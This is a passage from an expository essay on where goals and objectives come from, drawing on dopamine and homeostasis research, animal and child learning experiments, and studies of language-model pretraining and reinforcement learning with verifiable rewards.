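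One reply is that a more general criterion is still progress, even if somebody supplies it. The novelty score in the maze does not mention the exit, and the same score would work if the exit were somewhere else, so whoever designed it deserves little credit for the particular route that the search finds. AlphaZero's reward, by contrast, is for winning the game its designers had chosen. The objection also goes too far if it rules out any system whose goals came from outside, because an animal's goals are its own even though it did not choose them. Nobody chooses to dislike thirst, for example, and Singh and colleagues show how that dislike could come from a process whose own criterion does not include water.

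The reply is convincing when the supplied criterion is simple compared with what it produces, provided we count everything that was supplied. Designers who simplify the objective may be relying on something else to guide the search. In the maze, the outer walls partly guided it, and when two of them were removed, novelty search went from succeeding almost every time to failing 95 times in 100. Habitats is hard to assess on this basis because its survival rule fits into one sentence and its prompts into a few pages, but its language models contain a great deal of human knowledge about which goals are worth trying.

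That knowledge fills a gap that Lehman and Stanley had noticed. After solving the maze, novelty search can indefinitely produce robots that stop in slightly different places, which are new by the chosen measure but wouldn't interest a person. Picbreeder relied on its visitors to decide what was interesting, and Habitats relies on a language model. Kanagawa and Doya's simulation comes closest to having no such judge, and the goals that evolved in it are also the simplest, little more than a liking for food and either a liking for effort or a dislike of it.

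## How animals and people come to have goals

In all the simulations of evolving rewards, a researcher wrote at least one rule by hand, even if it only decided which agents lived and died. Nobody wrote such a rule for a mouse or a child, so real animals are a better test of whether intelligence depends on a supplied objective. Many neuroscientists think brains learn by improving something very like an objective function, and they have good evidence for this in the case of reward. It is less clear how much of an animal's learning is due to reward, or whether reward can explain why a person takes up one goal and drops another.

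### Dopamine and bodily set points

The best evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Many reinforcement learning systems keep an estimate of the reward that will follow from each state, and they correct it after every step. The correction depends on the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV̂(next state) − V̂(present state)

Here r is the reward at this step, V̂ is the estimate and γ is the discount factor. Suppose an animal hears a tone and then gets juice worth 1, and let γ be 1 to keep the sums simple. At first the animal expects nothing, so the juice gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After many repetitions, the estimate after the tone has risen to 1, and the juice gives an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The tone now gives an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, because the animal could not predict when the tone would come. If the juice does not arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

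*Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023) reviews the evidence that dopamine cells in the midbrain signal this error. They fire more when an unexpected reward arrives, and dopamine rises in the striatum, a region that helps to select actions. There it strengthens connections that were active just before the reward, which makes the animal more likely to repeat the action. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (2017) describes the opposite case, in which a disappointing outcome lowers the value the animal attaches to the preceding cue. Unlike Skinner's account of speech, this account is supported by recordings of dopamine in learning animals, which could have failed to match the formula.

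The formula doesn't specify where the reward r comes from, but in an animal the body may supply it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) describes a family of theories, including one by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, that derive reward from the need to keep variables such as temperature and water within safe limits. Each variable has a set point, and whatever brings the body closer to it is rewarding. In a simple version, the animal's drive is the square of its distance from the set point, and the reward is how much the drive falls. An animal that is 6 units short of water and drinks 2 reduces its drive from 36 to 16, for a reward of 20. If it is 2 units short, the same drink reduces the drive from 4 to 0, for a reward of 4. If it needs no water, the drink raises the drive from 0 to 4, for a reward of −4.

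Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues applied the idea of objectives to the brain more widely in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019). They proposed that neuroscientists explain a circuit the way engineers explain an artificial network, by its architecture, its learning rule and the cost function that its learning reduces. It may be possible to describe the cost function briefly even if there is no short description of what each of a million neurons does. The proposal allows different circuits to have different cost functions, and none of these has to involve reward. But some reward function fits any behaviour, so finding a cost function that fits a circuit explains little unless the function is simple and predicts something new.

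### Learning before there is a reward

Animals also learn things that bring them no obvious reward at the time. *Tell me why* (2024) describes an experiment by the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, in which three groups of hungry rats ran through a maze daily. One group found food at the end from the first day and grew steadily faster. Another never found any and improved little. The third found no food until the eleventh day, then caught up with the first group and even overtook it. Apparently these rats had been learning the layout the whole time but had no reason to hurry until the food appeared.

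Psychologists call this latent learning. The evidence for it is good but less conclusive than many students are told. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (2006), a survey of 48 introductory textbooks, lists as a persistent error the claim that such experiments conclusively show that learning needs no reinforcement. Leaving the maze was a small reward for the unfed rats. The evidence is weaker for Tolman's bolder claim, that rats carry a map from which they can work out short cuts. In 1946, when experimenters blocked the old path, 19 of 53 rats took a new one that led towards the food. But Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, found that animals or people took the short cut more often than chance in only 17% of 47 such experiments. This does not count against latent learning, because a rat can learn the corridors of a maze without being able to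 work out a short cut.

Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, gave 20 mice a harder maze, with 63 junctions, 64 dead ends and a tunnel to the home cage. They left each mouse alone for seven hours in the dark, with no training. Ten mice were thirsty and could drink only from a port at one of the dead ends. The other ten had food and water in the cage and no reward in the maze. One of these barely entered the maze, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

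All ten thirsty mice found the water port within 2,000 seconds. The shortest route to it takes six correct choices among three options each, so a mouse choosing at random would get it right once in 729 attempts. After about ten drinks, the mice made wrong turns at little more than a third of their initial rate, and late in the night about three-quarters of the runs were perfect. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that this is a thousand times faster than learning in the usual laboratory tasks, where a mouse picks one of two options. Nearly all the mice found the way out without practice. On their first trip they went as far as a dead end and then ran straight to the exit, usually by a route that overlapped little with the way in. Reward could not have trained that run, because the mouse had never made it before.

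The unrewarded mice spent 44% of the night in the maze, compared with 47% for the thirsty mice, and searched it just as efficiently. A searcher that never revisited a dead end would need 32 visits to cover half of them. Mice in both groups took about 83, and a simulated mouse that turned at random took about 139. Rosenberg and colleagues also report that the unrewarded mice spent 95% of their time in the maze exploring, but this figure means little because the researchers counted everything except the walk to the exit as exploring.

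They suspect that patrolling is rewarding in itself. This may be true, but it adds a reward where one was missing, which is what Roitblat complains about. Testing the idea would require saying exactly what the reward is for. If it were for novelty, the mice should have lost interest as the maze became familiar, yet they kept exploring all night. A reward for checking whether anything had changed would fit better. *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the same laboratory, uses computer models to argue that much of the learning happens before the first reward, as the animal builds a model of its surroundings. Mice without a neocortex or a hippocampus, the regions that researchers usually credit with such learning, could do it too, although they explored less efficiently and so learned later.

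If reward does not drive this learning, prediction errors might. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats during sensory preconditioning. In this task, an animal first learns that one neutral cue follows another, and only later that one of the cues leads to a reward. In both brain regions they recorded from, dopamine tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as the reward. So the signal that provides the best evidence for reward learning also responds to surprises that involve no reward. This counts against the idea that all learning serves reward directly, but it supports the broader idea that brains learn by reducing some error.

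### A dopamine signal without value

A different kind of dopamine signal seems unrelated to how good or bad an outcome is. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained thirsty mice to poke their noses into a central port, listen to a burst of tones, and go left or right for water depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. In the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, dopamine rose with rewards and dipped when none came. In the tail of the striatum, towards the back, it rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere and hardly changed with the outcome, even when the reward was larger or smaller than usual.

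Greenstreet and colleagues argue that the tail of the striatum receives an action prediction error, which is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a mouse goes left in a situation where it has gone left half the time, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it goes left nine times in ten, the error for going left is 0.1. The recordings fitted this account. The signal shrank as the mice learned, was smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound, and grew again when white noise replaced the familiar sound.

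The researchers then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail as the mice chose one side. This did not change the choice in progress, but the mice came to choose that side more often over the session. In a separate test, they neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation. The signal therefore made them repeat an action without making it pleasant.

Such a signal cannot teach an animal what to do. A simulated learner with only this signal repeats whatever it has done so far, so at the start of this task it goes left and right equally often. When Greenstreet and colleagues combined it with a reward-driven learner, the pair learned faster than the reward-driven learner alone. The mice seemed to learn in the same way. Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum made little difference early in training, but the effect grew steadily once the mice were right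 more than 65% of the time. Mice appear to find the right action through reward, then turn it into a habit through repetition. Dopamine in this region probably has other roles too, since the researchers also saw it respond to threats, as other laboratories had.

The finding rules out reward as the brain's only learning signal, but the brain may still have objectives. Learning reduces an action prediction error, just as it reduces a language model's error in predicting the next word. The dopamine released after neutral cues and after actions suggests that the brain has several learning signals.

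### Why a songbird needs two rewards

Byrnes (2021) gives a reason to expect this in *Reward Is Not Enough*, a post with the same title as Glukhov's essay. Byrnes asks the reader to design the brain of a young bird that should learn to sing well, but also has to divide its time between practising and looking for food. The brain can already judge how good a song sounds.

Suppose a bird's song quality runs from 0 to 1, foraging gives a constant reward of 0.5, and practice gives a reward equal to the song's quality. A beginner at 0.2 forages and never improves, while an expert at 0.9 practises all day. If the reward for practice is instead 1 minus the quality, the beginner gets 0.8 and practises, but the part of the brain that controls the voice now gets more reward for singing badly. Rewarding improvement does not work either, because a bird that sings badly and improves slowly would get almost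 no reward for practising, although it needs practice most. It would also be hard for the bird's genes to reward it for wanting to sing well, because most birds probably cannot form such an abstract thought.

Byrnes's solution is to give each part of the brain its own reward signal. The part that controls the voice gets more reward for a better song, and the part that allocates time gets more reward for practising when the song is bad. Citing a 2011 paper by Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg, Byrnes writes that evolution found the same solution. A perfect learner with unlimited time would not need separate signals, because a single reward for leaving offspring would eventually teach it both how to sing and when to practise. But the argument is about real birds, whose lives are short. Similarly, in the simulation by Singh and colleagues, a dislike of thirst helped an animal that had too little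 time to discover the value of water.

Some parts of a brain should not learn from reward at all. Byrnes imagines a man called Ned who is camping when he hears a scuttling noise, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. If the fright adjusted every connection in Ned's brain to make such frights rarer, he would be less keen on camping, as intended. But he would also be less likely to open his eyes when he heard a noise, and his visual system would be less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. For perception to stay accurate, it has to learn from something other than reward, such as errors in predicting what the eyes will see next.

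Byrnes uses this to challenge Silver and colleagues' claim that reward is enough for intelligence. If reward means success in evolution, the claim is trivially true, because evolution produced people. If it means a signal that trains an animal during its life, the claim is mostly false, because brains also learn in other ways and do some things without learning. Silver and colleagues could consistently answer that a system with several kinds of learning can still maximise reward, because they don't specify how the agent works inside. Byrnes accepts this answer but doubts that readers would take the paper to mean it. The answer would also make the hypothesis much less useful to someone trying to build such a system, who would have to find out what the other kinds of learning are.

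### From set points to evolution

A theory of set points explains why water is rewarding to a thirsty animal, but not why the set points have the values they do. Hamidi and Deacon trace reward to set points and set points to evolution. Evolution also explains why the squirrel dislikes hunger.

Hamidi and Deacon do not think natural selection is a complete explanation, because it needs things that already maintain themselves and reproduce with variation, and it cannot explain how the first of these arose. Deacon's own theory, autogenesis, describes how this might have happened. Some chemicals speed up one another's production and, in the process, make molecules that assemble into a container. The container keeps the chemicals together, and if it breaks, they can rebuild it. Hamidi and Deacon regard this as the simplest system with standards of its own, since it can succeed or fail at persisting.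 They admit that they have not shown how to get from such a system to a brain. The origin of life is a gap in the explanation, but a biologist can explain thirst without explaining the first cell, so the gap does not reopen the regress of objectives.

Hamidi and Deacon also point out that a bodily drive often works as a limit rather than a quantity to trade against others. With the squared drives above and equal weights, a drink worth 20 would outweigh the penalty of 16 for a body temperature four degrees too high, although such a fever could kill. A steeper formula near the danger point would fix this case, but it would not help an animal that has to gather as much food as it can while keeping its average risk below some level. This goal has the same form as the delivery firm's cap on average energy use, which no single reward can express.

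Inherited rewards do not determine what a person will pursue, either. *Reward Function Design*, a later post by Byrnes, gives the example of people who refuse a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted, even though taking it would be very rewarding. Byrnes explains that people choose between plans using learned estimates of their value, and that reward corrects an estimate only after the event, so someone who never takes the drug never receives the correction. Some people even act to change their own rewards, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. Evolution did not supply such a person's goal of staying sober, though it may have supplied the rewards from which they learned.

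### Pencils on the wall

Children at play adopt goals that are much harder to trace to any need. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) set up two rooms for 38 four- and five-year-olds. One had a cup of pencils on a low desk and more pencils stuck to the wall, some so high that a child had to jump for them. The other had a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet. Every child visited both. In one room the experimenter asked for help getting a pencil or the stickers, and in the other the experimenter suggested a game of trying to get them.

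Chu and Schulz ran a further experiment twice. Children aged four and five looked for a ball that might be in a single drawer or in a set of twelve, or for a musical button that might be on a toy with two buttons or on one with eight. Starting with the smaller set is the sensible approach.

| Task | Took the harder way when asked to help | Took the harder way in play |
|---|---|---|
| Pencils | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
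| Stickers | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Search, first run | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Search, second run | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Most children took a pencil from the cup when asked to fetch one, but most chose the wall when asked to play. The difference for the pencils could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but the combined results for the two rooms are very unlikely to be, and the search tasks showed the same pattern. When the experimenter asked which search was easier, most of the older children knew. Three-year-olds did not, and mostly chose the larger set whether or not they were playing.

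The children who took the harder way acted systematically. All 13 who went for the wall reached straight up for their pencil, and 11 of the 12 who did not walk straight to the stickers followed the spiral. Chu and Schulz call this behavior conditionally rational, meaning efficient given a goal the child has made up. Lake and colleagues had something similar in mind when they asked the reader to imagine playing Frostbite for the lowest possible score.

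The children's goals came partly from the experimenter, who named the target and suggested a game, and partly from the wall and the spiral, which lent themselves to particular games. Most of the children added a constraint, such as getting the stickers without leaving the path. A few went further. One walked the spiral backwards, another went round it five times, and another used one pencil to swat at a second. Someone who thinks reward explains these choices could say that jumping is fun, and the experiments do not rule this out. But the choices changed with the instruction while the rooms stayed the same, so any such reward must depend on what children think they are doing.

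### Gershman's subjective functions

Gershman offers a formula for how an agent might choose its own goals. The scheme has two levels. At the upper level, the agent picks a goal, such as reaching a certain place, which sets the reward to 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. At the lower level, it learns to reach the goal by ordinary reinforcement learning. Gershman calls the quantity that guides the upper level a subjective function because it depends on the agent's state.

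If the agent simply picked the goal with the highest expected reward, it would choose the nearest easy one again and again. Gershman's agent therefore looks for pleasant surprises. The worth of a goal, U, is the total prediction error the agent can expect while pursuing it, with later errors discounted:

U = average of (δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …) = V − V̂

V is the agent's true expected return from pursuing the goal, and V̂ is its present estimate of that return, which the formula holds fixed. The sum reduces to a difference because each later estimate is added once and subtracted once. Suppose the goal is one step away and γ is 0.8, so V = 0.8. The agent's estimate is 0.5 at the start and 0.7 at the goal. The first error is 0 + 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.06, and the second is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. With the second error discounted, the sum is 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.3, which equals 0.8 − 0.5. As the agent learns,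 its estimate rises to 0.8, U falls to zero and the goal no longer attracts the agent.

Here is how an agent learning the piano might rank four goals:

| Goal | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tune it already plays well | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A harder tune within its reach | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A concerto far beyond it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A piece that is harder than it thinks | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

The agent chooses the harder tune, whereas an agent that maximised V would keep playing the familiar one forever. People still enjoy things they have mastered, so Gershman also gives a mixed version, V − (1 − α)V̂, in which α sets the weight of ordinary reward. With α at 0.25, the harder tune is worth 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.425 at first and is still worth 0.2 once the estimate is right.

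Gershman sets five criteria for a good subjective function:

1. The agent should come to cover many goals and not circle among a few. With this formula, it loses interest in a goal once it has mastered it.
2. Coverage should grow efficiently. Goals that are much too easy or much too hard have a U of zero or less.
3. Choosing goals should need little extra machinery. The agent already computes prediction errors in order to learn.
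4. The agent should find it hard to fool itself. If it made every state rewarding, it would come to expect the reward, and U would fall to zero.
5. The result should not depend on delicate choices about what belongs in the state, such as whether to include hunger.

Gershman argues for the first four and only asserts the fifth. Gershman reports no simulations and says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

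One difficulty is that the agent does not know V. If it knew that V was 0.8, it would adopt 0.8 as its estimate, and the goal would stop attracting it before it had practised at all. It has to expect its estimate to be too low without knowing the right one. This is possible, since a pianist may have noticed that new pieces usually turn out easier than they look. But the choice of goals then also depends on an estimate of how wrong the agent's estimates tend to be, and Gershman does not work out how the agent would learn this.

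An agent could also cheat by staying pessimistic. If it mastered the harder tune but kept its estimate at 0.5, U would stay at 0.3 for good. Gershman answers that an agent would reduce V by slowing its learning, which is reasonable while the agent is still improving but less so after it has mastered the goal. Byrnes's case for keeping perception separate from reward suggests training the estimates on accuracy alone, so that the agent has no way to keep them low.

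Byrnes's songbird raises a more serious problem. Until the agent reaches its goal, the prediction error is roughly the rate at which the goal's value is rising, which is very close to the reward for improvement that Byrnes rejected. A bird that chose goals by U would give up singing if its song improved slowly, however much it needed the skill. The formula therefore works better for goals an agent can safely drop than for goals it needs to live or breed.

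### Do people choose goals this way?

Several findings about people fit the formula. Their moment-to-moment happiness in a gambling task depends strongly on recent prediction errors. They prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is lower. In several studies they chose tasks at which they were improving. Other findings fit only with an added assumption. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons preferred an option that gave food half the time to one that always gave it, provided a coloured light announced the result in advance. Gershman suggests that the pigeons underestimated the value of the less reliable option, so good news was a pleasant surprise. People at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid genetic testing, and Gershman suggests that they are too optimistic, so any news is likely to be bad.

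A theory that explains both seeking information and avoiding it, by assuming pessimism in one case and optimism in the other, risks becoming another explanation after the fact. Both assumptions have some independent support. People at risk of the disease tend to underestimate their risk. The pigeons' preference appears mainly when the delay between the light and the food is long, which is when Gershman would expect them to be most pessimistic.

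Gershman also cites the pencils and the spiral, arguing that jumping gives a child less predictable results and therefore more to learn from. Chu and Schulz interpret their results differently. They argue that rewards for learning do not adequately explain human play, because children go to needless effort even in activities they have already mastered. They suggest that children enjoy making up a problem and thinking within its limits, which may later help them find ideas they would not otherwise have had. The child who went round the spiral five times seems to support them, since a fifth lap holds few surprises, unless each lap counted as a new goal.

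### What the rewriting does to the critique

Gershman concedes that a designer can always rewrite a two-level scheme as an ordinary reward problem. The designer adds the current goal and the agent's estimates to the state and treats picking a goal as one more action. The reward is then a fixed rule, but the problem is much larger. In a maze with 100 places, any of which could be the goal, an agent that has settled on one needs a policy for 100 states. The rewritten version has 10,000 combinations of place and goal, even before it includes the estimates.

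The concession means critics cannot say that reinforcement learning has no way to express self-generated goals, but it does not follow that the goals are supplied. The fixed rule specifies no particular goal, and what the agent wants still depends on what it has practised. A theorist could also rewrite a child's choices as an ordinary reward problem. If the rewriting showed that a machine's goals were not its own, it would show the same about the child's. Whether a goal belongs to an agent must depend on something other than the form of the mathematics, such as where the rule came from or whether anything is at stake for the agent.

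The agent's history explains why it practises one tune and not another, but not why it seeks pleasant surprises at all. Evolution might explain this in people, if ancestors who worked at what they could improve left more descendants, though Gershman gives no evidence that they did. A machine still seeks pleasant surprises because a researcher chose the formula, although the researcher deserves little credit for the goals that follow from one as short as U = V − V̂.

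The designer contributes more through the list of possible goals. In Gershman's main version, a goal is a state to reach, and the designer has already decided what counts as a state. A system that records only where the child is standing can't represent the goal of walking backwards round a spiral to a box of stickers. Gershman notes that the scheme extends easily to richer kinds of reward, but the designer would still have to include the path so far and the direction the child is facing before the agent could choose such a goal.

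## What language models do with a training objective, and without a task

A language model can describe almost any goal that a person can, even walking backwards round a spiral, so nobody has to list the goals in advance. It learned to do this by predicting the next word, an objective unrelated to goals. Critics doubt that next-word prediction can lead to intelligence, and researchers disagree about how much the rewards that people add later contribute.

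### What it takes to predict the next word

The blog post *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* argues that a better predictor need not be more intelligent. Suppose an engineer wants a program that can beat anyone at chess, and trains a network to predict the next move in every recorded game. The network learns to play well, but also to play badly, to copy each player's style, and to favour the King's Indian Defence in games from the 1960s, because all of this lowers the loss. The recorded games fill several gigabytes, while the chess program Stockfish fits into 3 or 4 megabytes, including everything it uses to judge a position. By this measure, the games contain at least a thousand times more information than a strong player needs.

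The blogger thinks human intelligence depends on discarding most of what we perceive, and that people use their values to decide what to keep. For example, a seven-year-old learns from an addition problem but ignores a calculus problem. A prediction loss doesn't include such values, so training pushes the model to learn everything.

The reply is that the useful patterns also lower the loss. A network that has learned every weak player's habits still cannot predict a grandmaster's next move well without some way of finding good moves. The surest way to predict the result of a long multiplication is to work it out. The Othello network that Kumar and colleagues describe is consistent with this reply, because it had learned to track the board although it was trained only to predict moves.

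Finding the decisive idea in a proof lowers a language model's loss, but a lower loss does not show that the model has found the idea. Suppose a single word carries that idea in a 1,000-word proof. A model that raises the word's probability from 0.01 to 0.9 reduces its loss on that word by the natural logarithm of 90, which is 4.5, or 0.0045 per word averaged over the proof. Another model could get the same improvement by making every word 0.45% more probable, for instance by learning the author's stock phrases. Perplexity is limited as a public measure for the same reason. Once a model has learned the stock phrases, however, it can reduce the loss further only by learning something harder.

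The blogger also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which a gain on one class of problems means a loss on others. But the theorem averages over all possible problems, including those with no pattern, so it does not show that a model must get worse at French as it gets better at chess. The blogger concludes that models trained this way will keep failing at new and difficult problems, and that no later stage of training can fix this. AI solutions to open mathematics problems have since refuted that conclusion, at least for models that also learn from reward. A reader had already objected that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and that a model could attempt problems and then train on its successes.

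Training a model to predict text does affect how it behaves on other tasks. McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that such a model should do better when the right answer is likely text, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the task. They asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was unlikely. A program that shifted the letters back would do equally well on both. In 2024 they ran similar tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. It did much better, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, but it was still more accurate, and needed less reasoning, when the answer was likely. Both models are now old, so the percentages don't show how well current models would do. People also find a smudged sentence easier to read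 if it makes sense, so the effect alone does not show that a system lacks understanding.

### Rewards for right answers, wrong answers and coin tosses

Developers now usually add a stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, or runs its code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. The algorithm scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer scores 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

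*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested whether a model improves because the rewards show it which answers are right. The experiments made the rewards progressively less informative. The main model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
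| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, but they hardly ever worked outside the Qwen family. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with random or wrong rewards, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with correct ones.

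Shao and colleagues attributed much of the improvement to a habit the Qwen model already had. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code, which it could not run, and made up the output. These answers were still right much more often than the others. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code to at least 90%. On average across the rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems where the model had switched from plain language to code. Making Qwen begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered the score of one Llama model by 21.6 points.

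This explains why more code helped, but not why random rewards led to more code, since the effects of random rewards should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the increase to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change a word's probability. If the limit is 20%, the algorithm stops raising a probability of 0.05 when it reaches 0.06. A word that starts at 0.9 can't reach its limit of 1.08, because no probability can exceed 1. Clipping therefore limits increases in rare behaviour more than in common behaviour. When the researchers switched clipping off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others.

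Other researchers explain the gains differently. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied a model's output is. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains but attributes them to test problems in the training data. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their wording, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Shao and colleagues themselves found a clear advantage for correct rewards on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

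Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the low score to a mismatch between the test's format and the format the model was trained on. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including the one that reported the gain, with official results and found discrepancies.

Memorised problems cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, got gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used two saved copies of an OLMo model, one from the end of the main training stage, when it had read mostly web pages, and one from early in the next stage, called mid-training, when developers add carefully chosen text about particular tasks. They trained both copies on the same answers with the same random rewards.

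| Who wrote the answers | Average gain of the earlier copy | Average gain of the later copy |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier copy | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| The later copy | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The difference between the columns must come from the copies, because everything else was the same. In another test, the researchers gave random rewards and replaced the questions with random text, but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The score in the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Picking out the best run requires knowing the right answers, so the averages are better evidence than the best scores.

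A coin toss contains no information about arithmetic, so these models must have learned the arithmetic before the rewards began. Crediting the reward with the Qwen model's 21 points would be a mistake like the one Roitblat warns about, except that here the reward would get credit that belongs to the earlier training. People supplied the text for that training, and in OLMo's case they chose the mid-training text for the purpose. This supports Roitblat's view that the training data is one of the human contributions.

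Correct rewards, by contrast, do appear to teach the model something. They produced the largest gain on MATH-500 and the clearest one on the newer competition. They also changed the Qwen model differently. Its use of code rose at first, then fell as its reasoning in plain language improved, which Shao and colleagues take as a sign of real learning.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Correct rewards might still only make a model more consistent at what it can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

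Here is a made-up case with two problems:

| Model | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model scores almost three times as high on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen and Llama models with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better on one attempt, but the base models (the versions before reward training) caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one benchmark, a base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts.

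Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. When the researchers read the base model's answers to 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one valid piece of reasoning for 24. The pattern also appeared in programming, where passing every test by guessing is nearly impossible. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already available in the base models. By contrast, training on a stronger model's worked answers extended the range of problems a model could solve.

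More recent evidence partly supports them. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the versions they started from, which could already reason at length. When answers had a tight length limit, most of the change in score came from how often the models finished within it. When the starting model had enough room, the trained model gained mainly by being right more often. Solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reward training changed a model's output without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

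In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a falling average can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is practically certain to solve it within 256, so more training on that problem cannot improve the 256-attempt score. But that training can make the model's answers less varied, so that it stops solving some other problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, the single-attempt score rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the 256-attempt score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve more. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, its 256-attempt score on difficult benchmarks rose above the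 base model's. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly finds that learning hard problems can extend a model's range while making it forget easy ones.

GRPO has particular trouble with hard problems. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, each equals the group's average and scores zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by using a stronger model as a teacher. In each of three rounds, the teacher wrote out solutions to ten problems that had taken the model more than 32 attempts and ten that it had not solved in 256. Reward training followed. Averaged over five models, the 256-attempt score rose 9.8 points above the base model's, whereas reward training alone lowered it by 0.5. The main comparison does not include models given only the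 teacher's solutions, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the teacher and how much from the reward.

Reward can also teach a model to combine skills. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned separate operations, such as f and g, but never saw one applied to the result of the other. Reward training then taught them the combination, f(g(x)), and the skill carried over to new settings. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model that learned the component skills and was then trained by reward scored 36.9% on the hardest test of combination, compared with 10.5% for a version trained instead on examples of the combined task.

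But in Qu's experiments, some small models that could reliably carry out every component still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution that the reward could reinforce. They began to improve once they were given a few examples of the components being combined. Qu concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether reward creates abilities without first asking what the model could already do.

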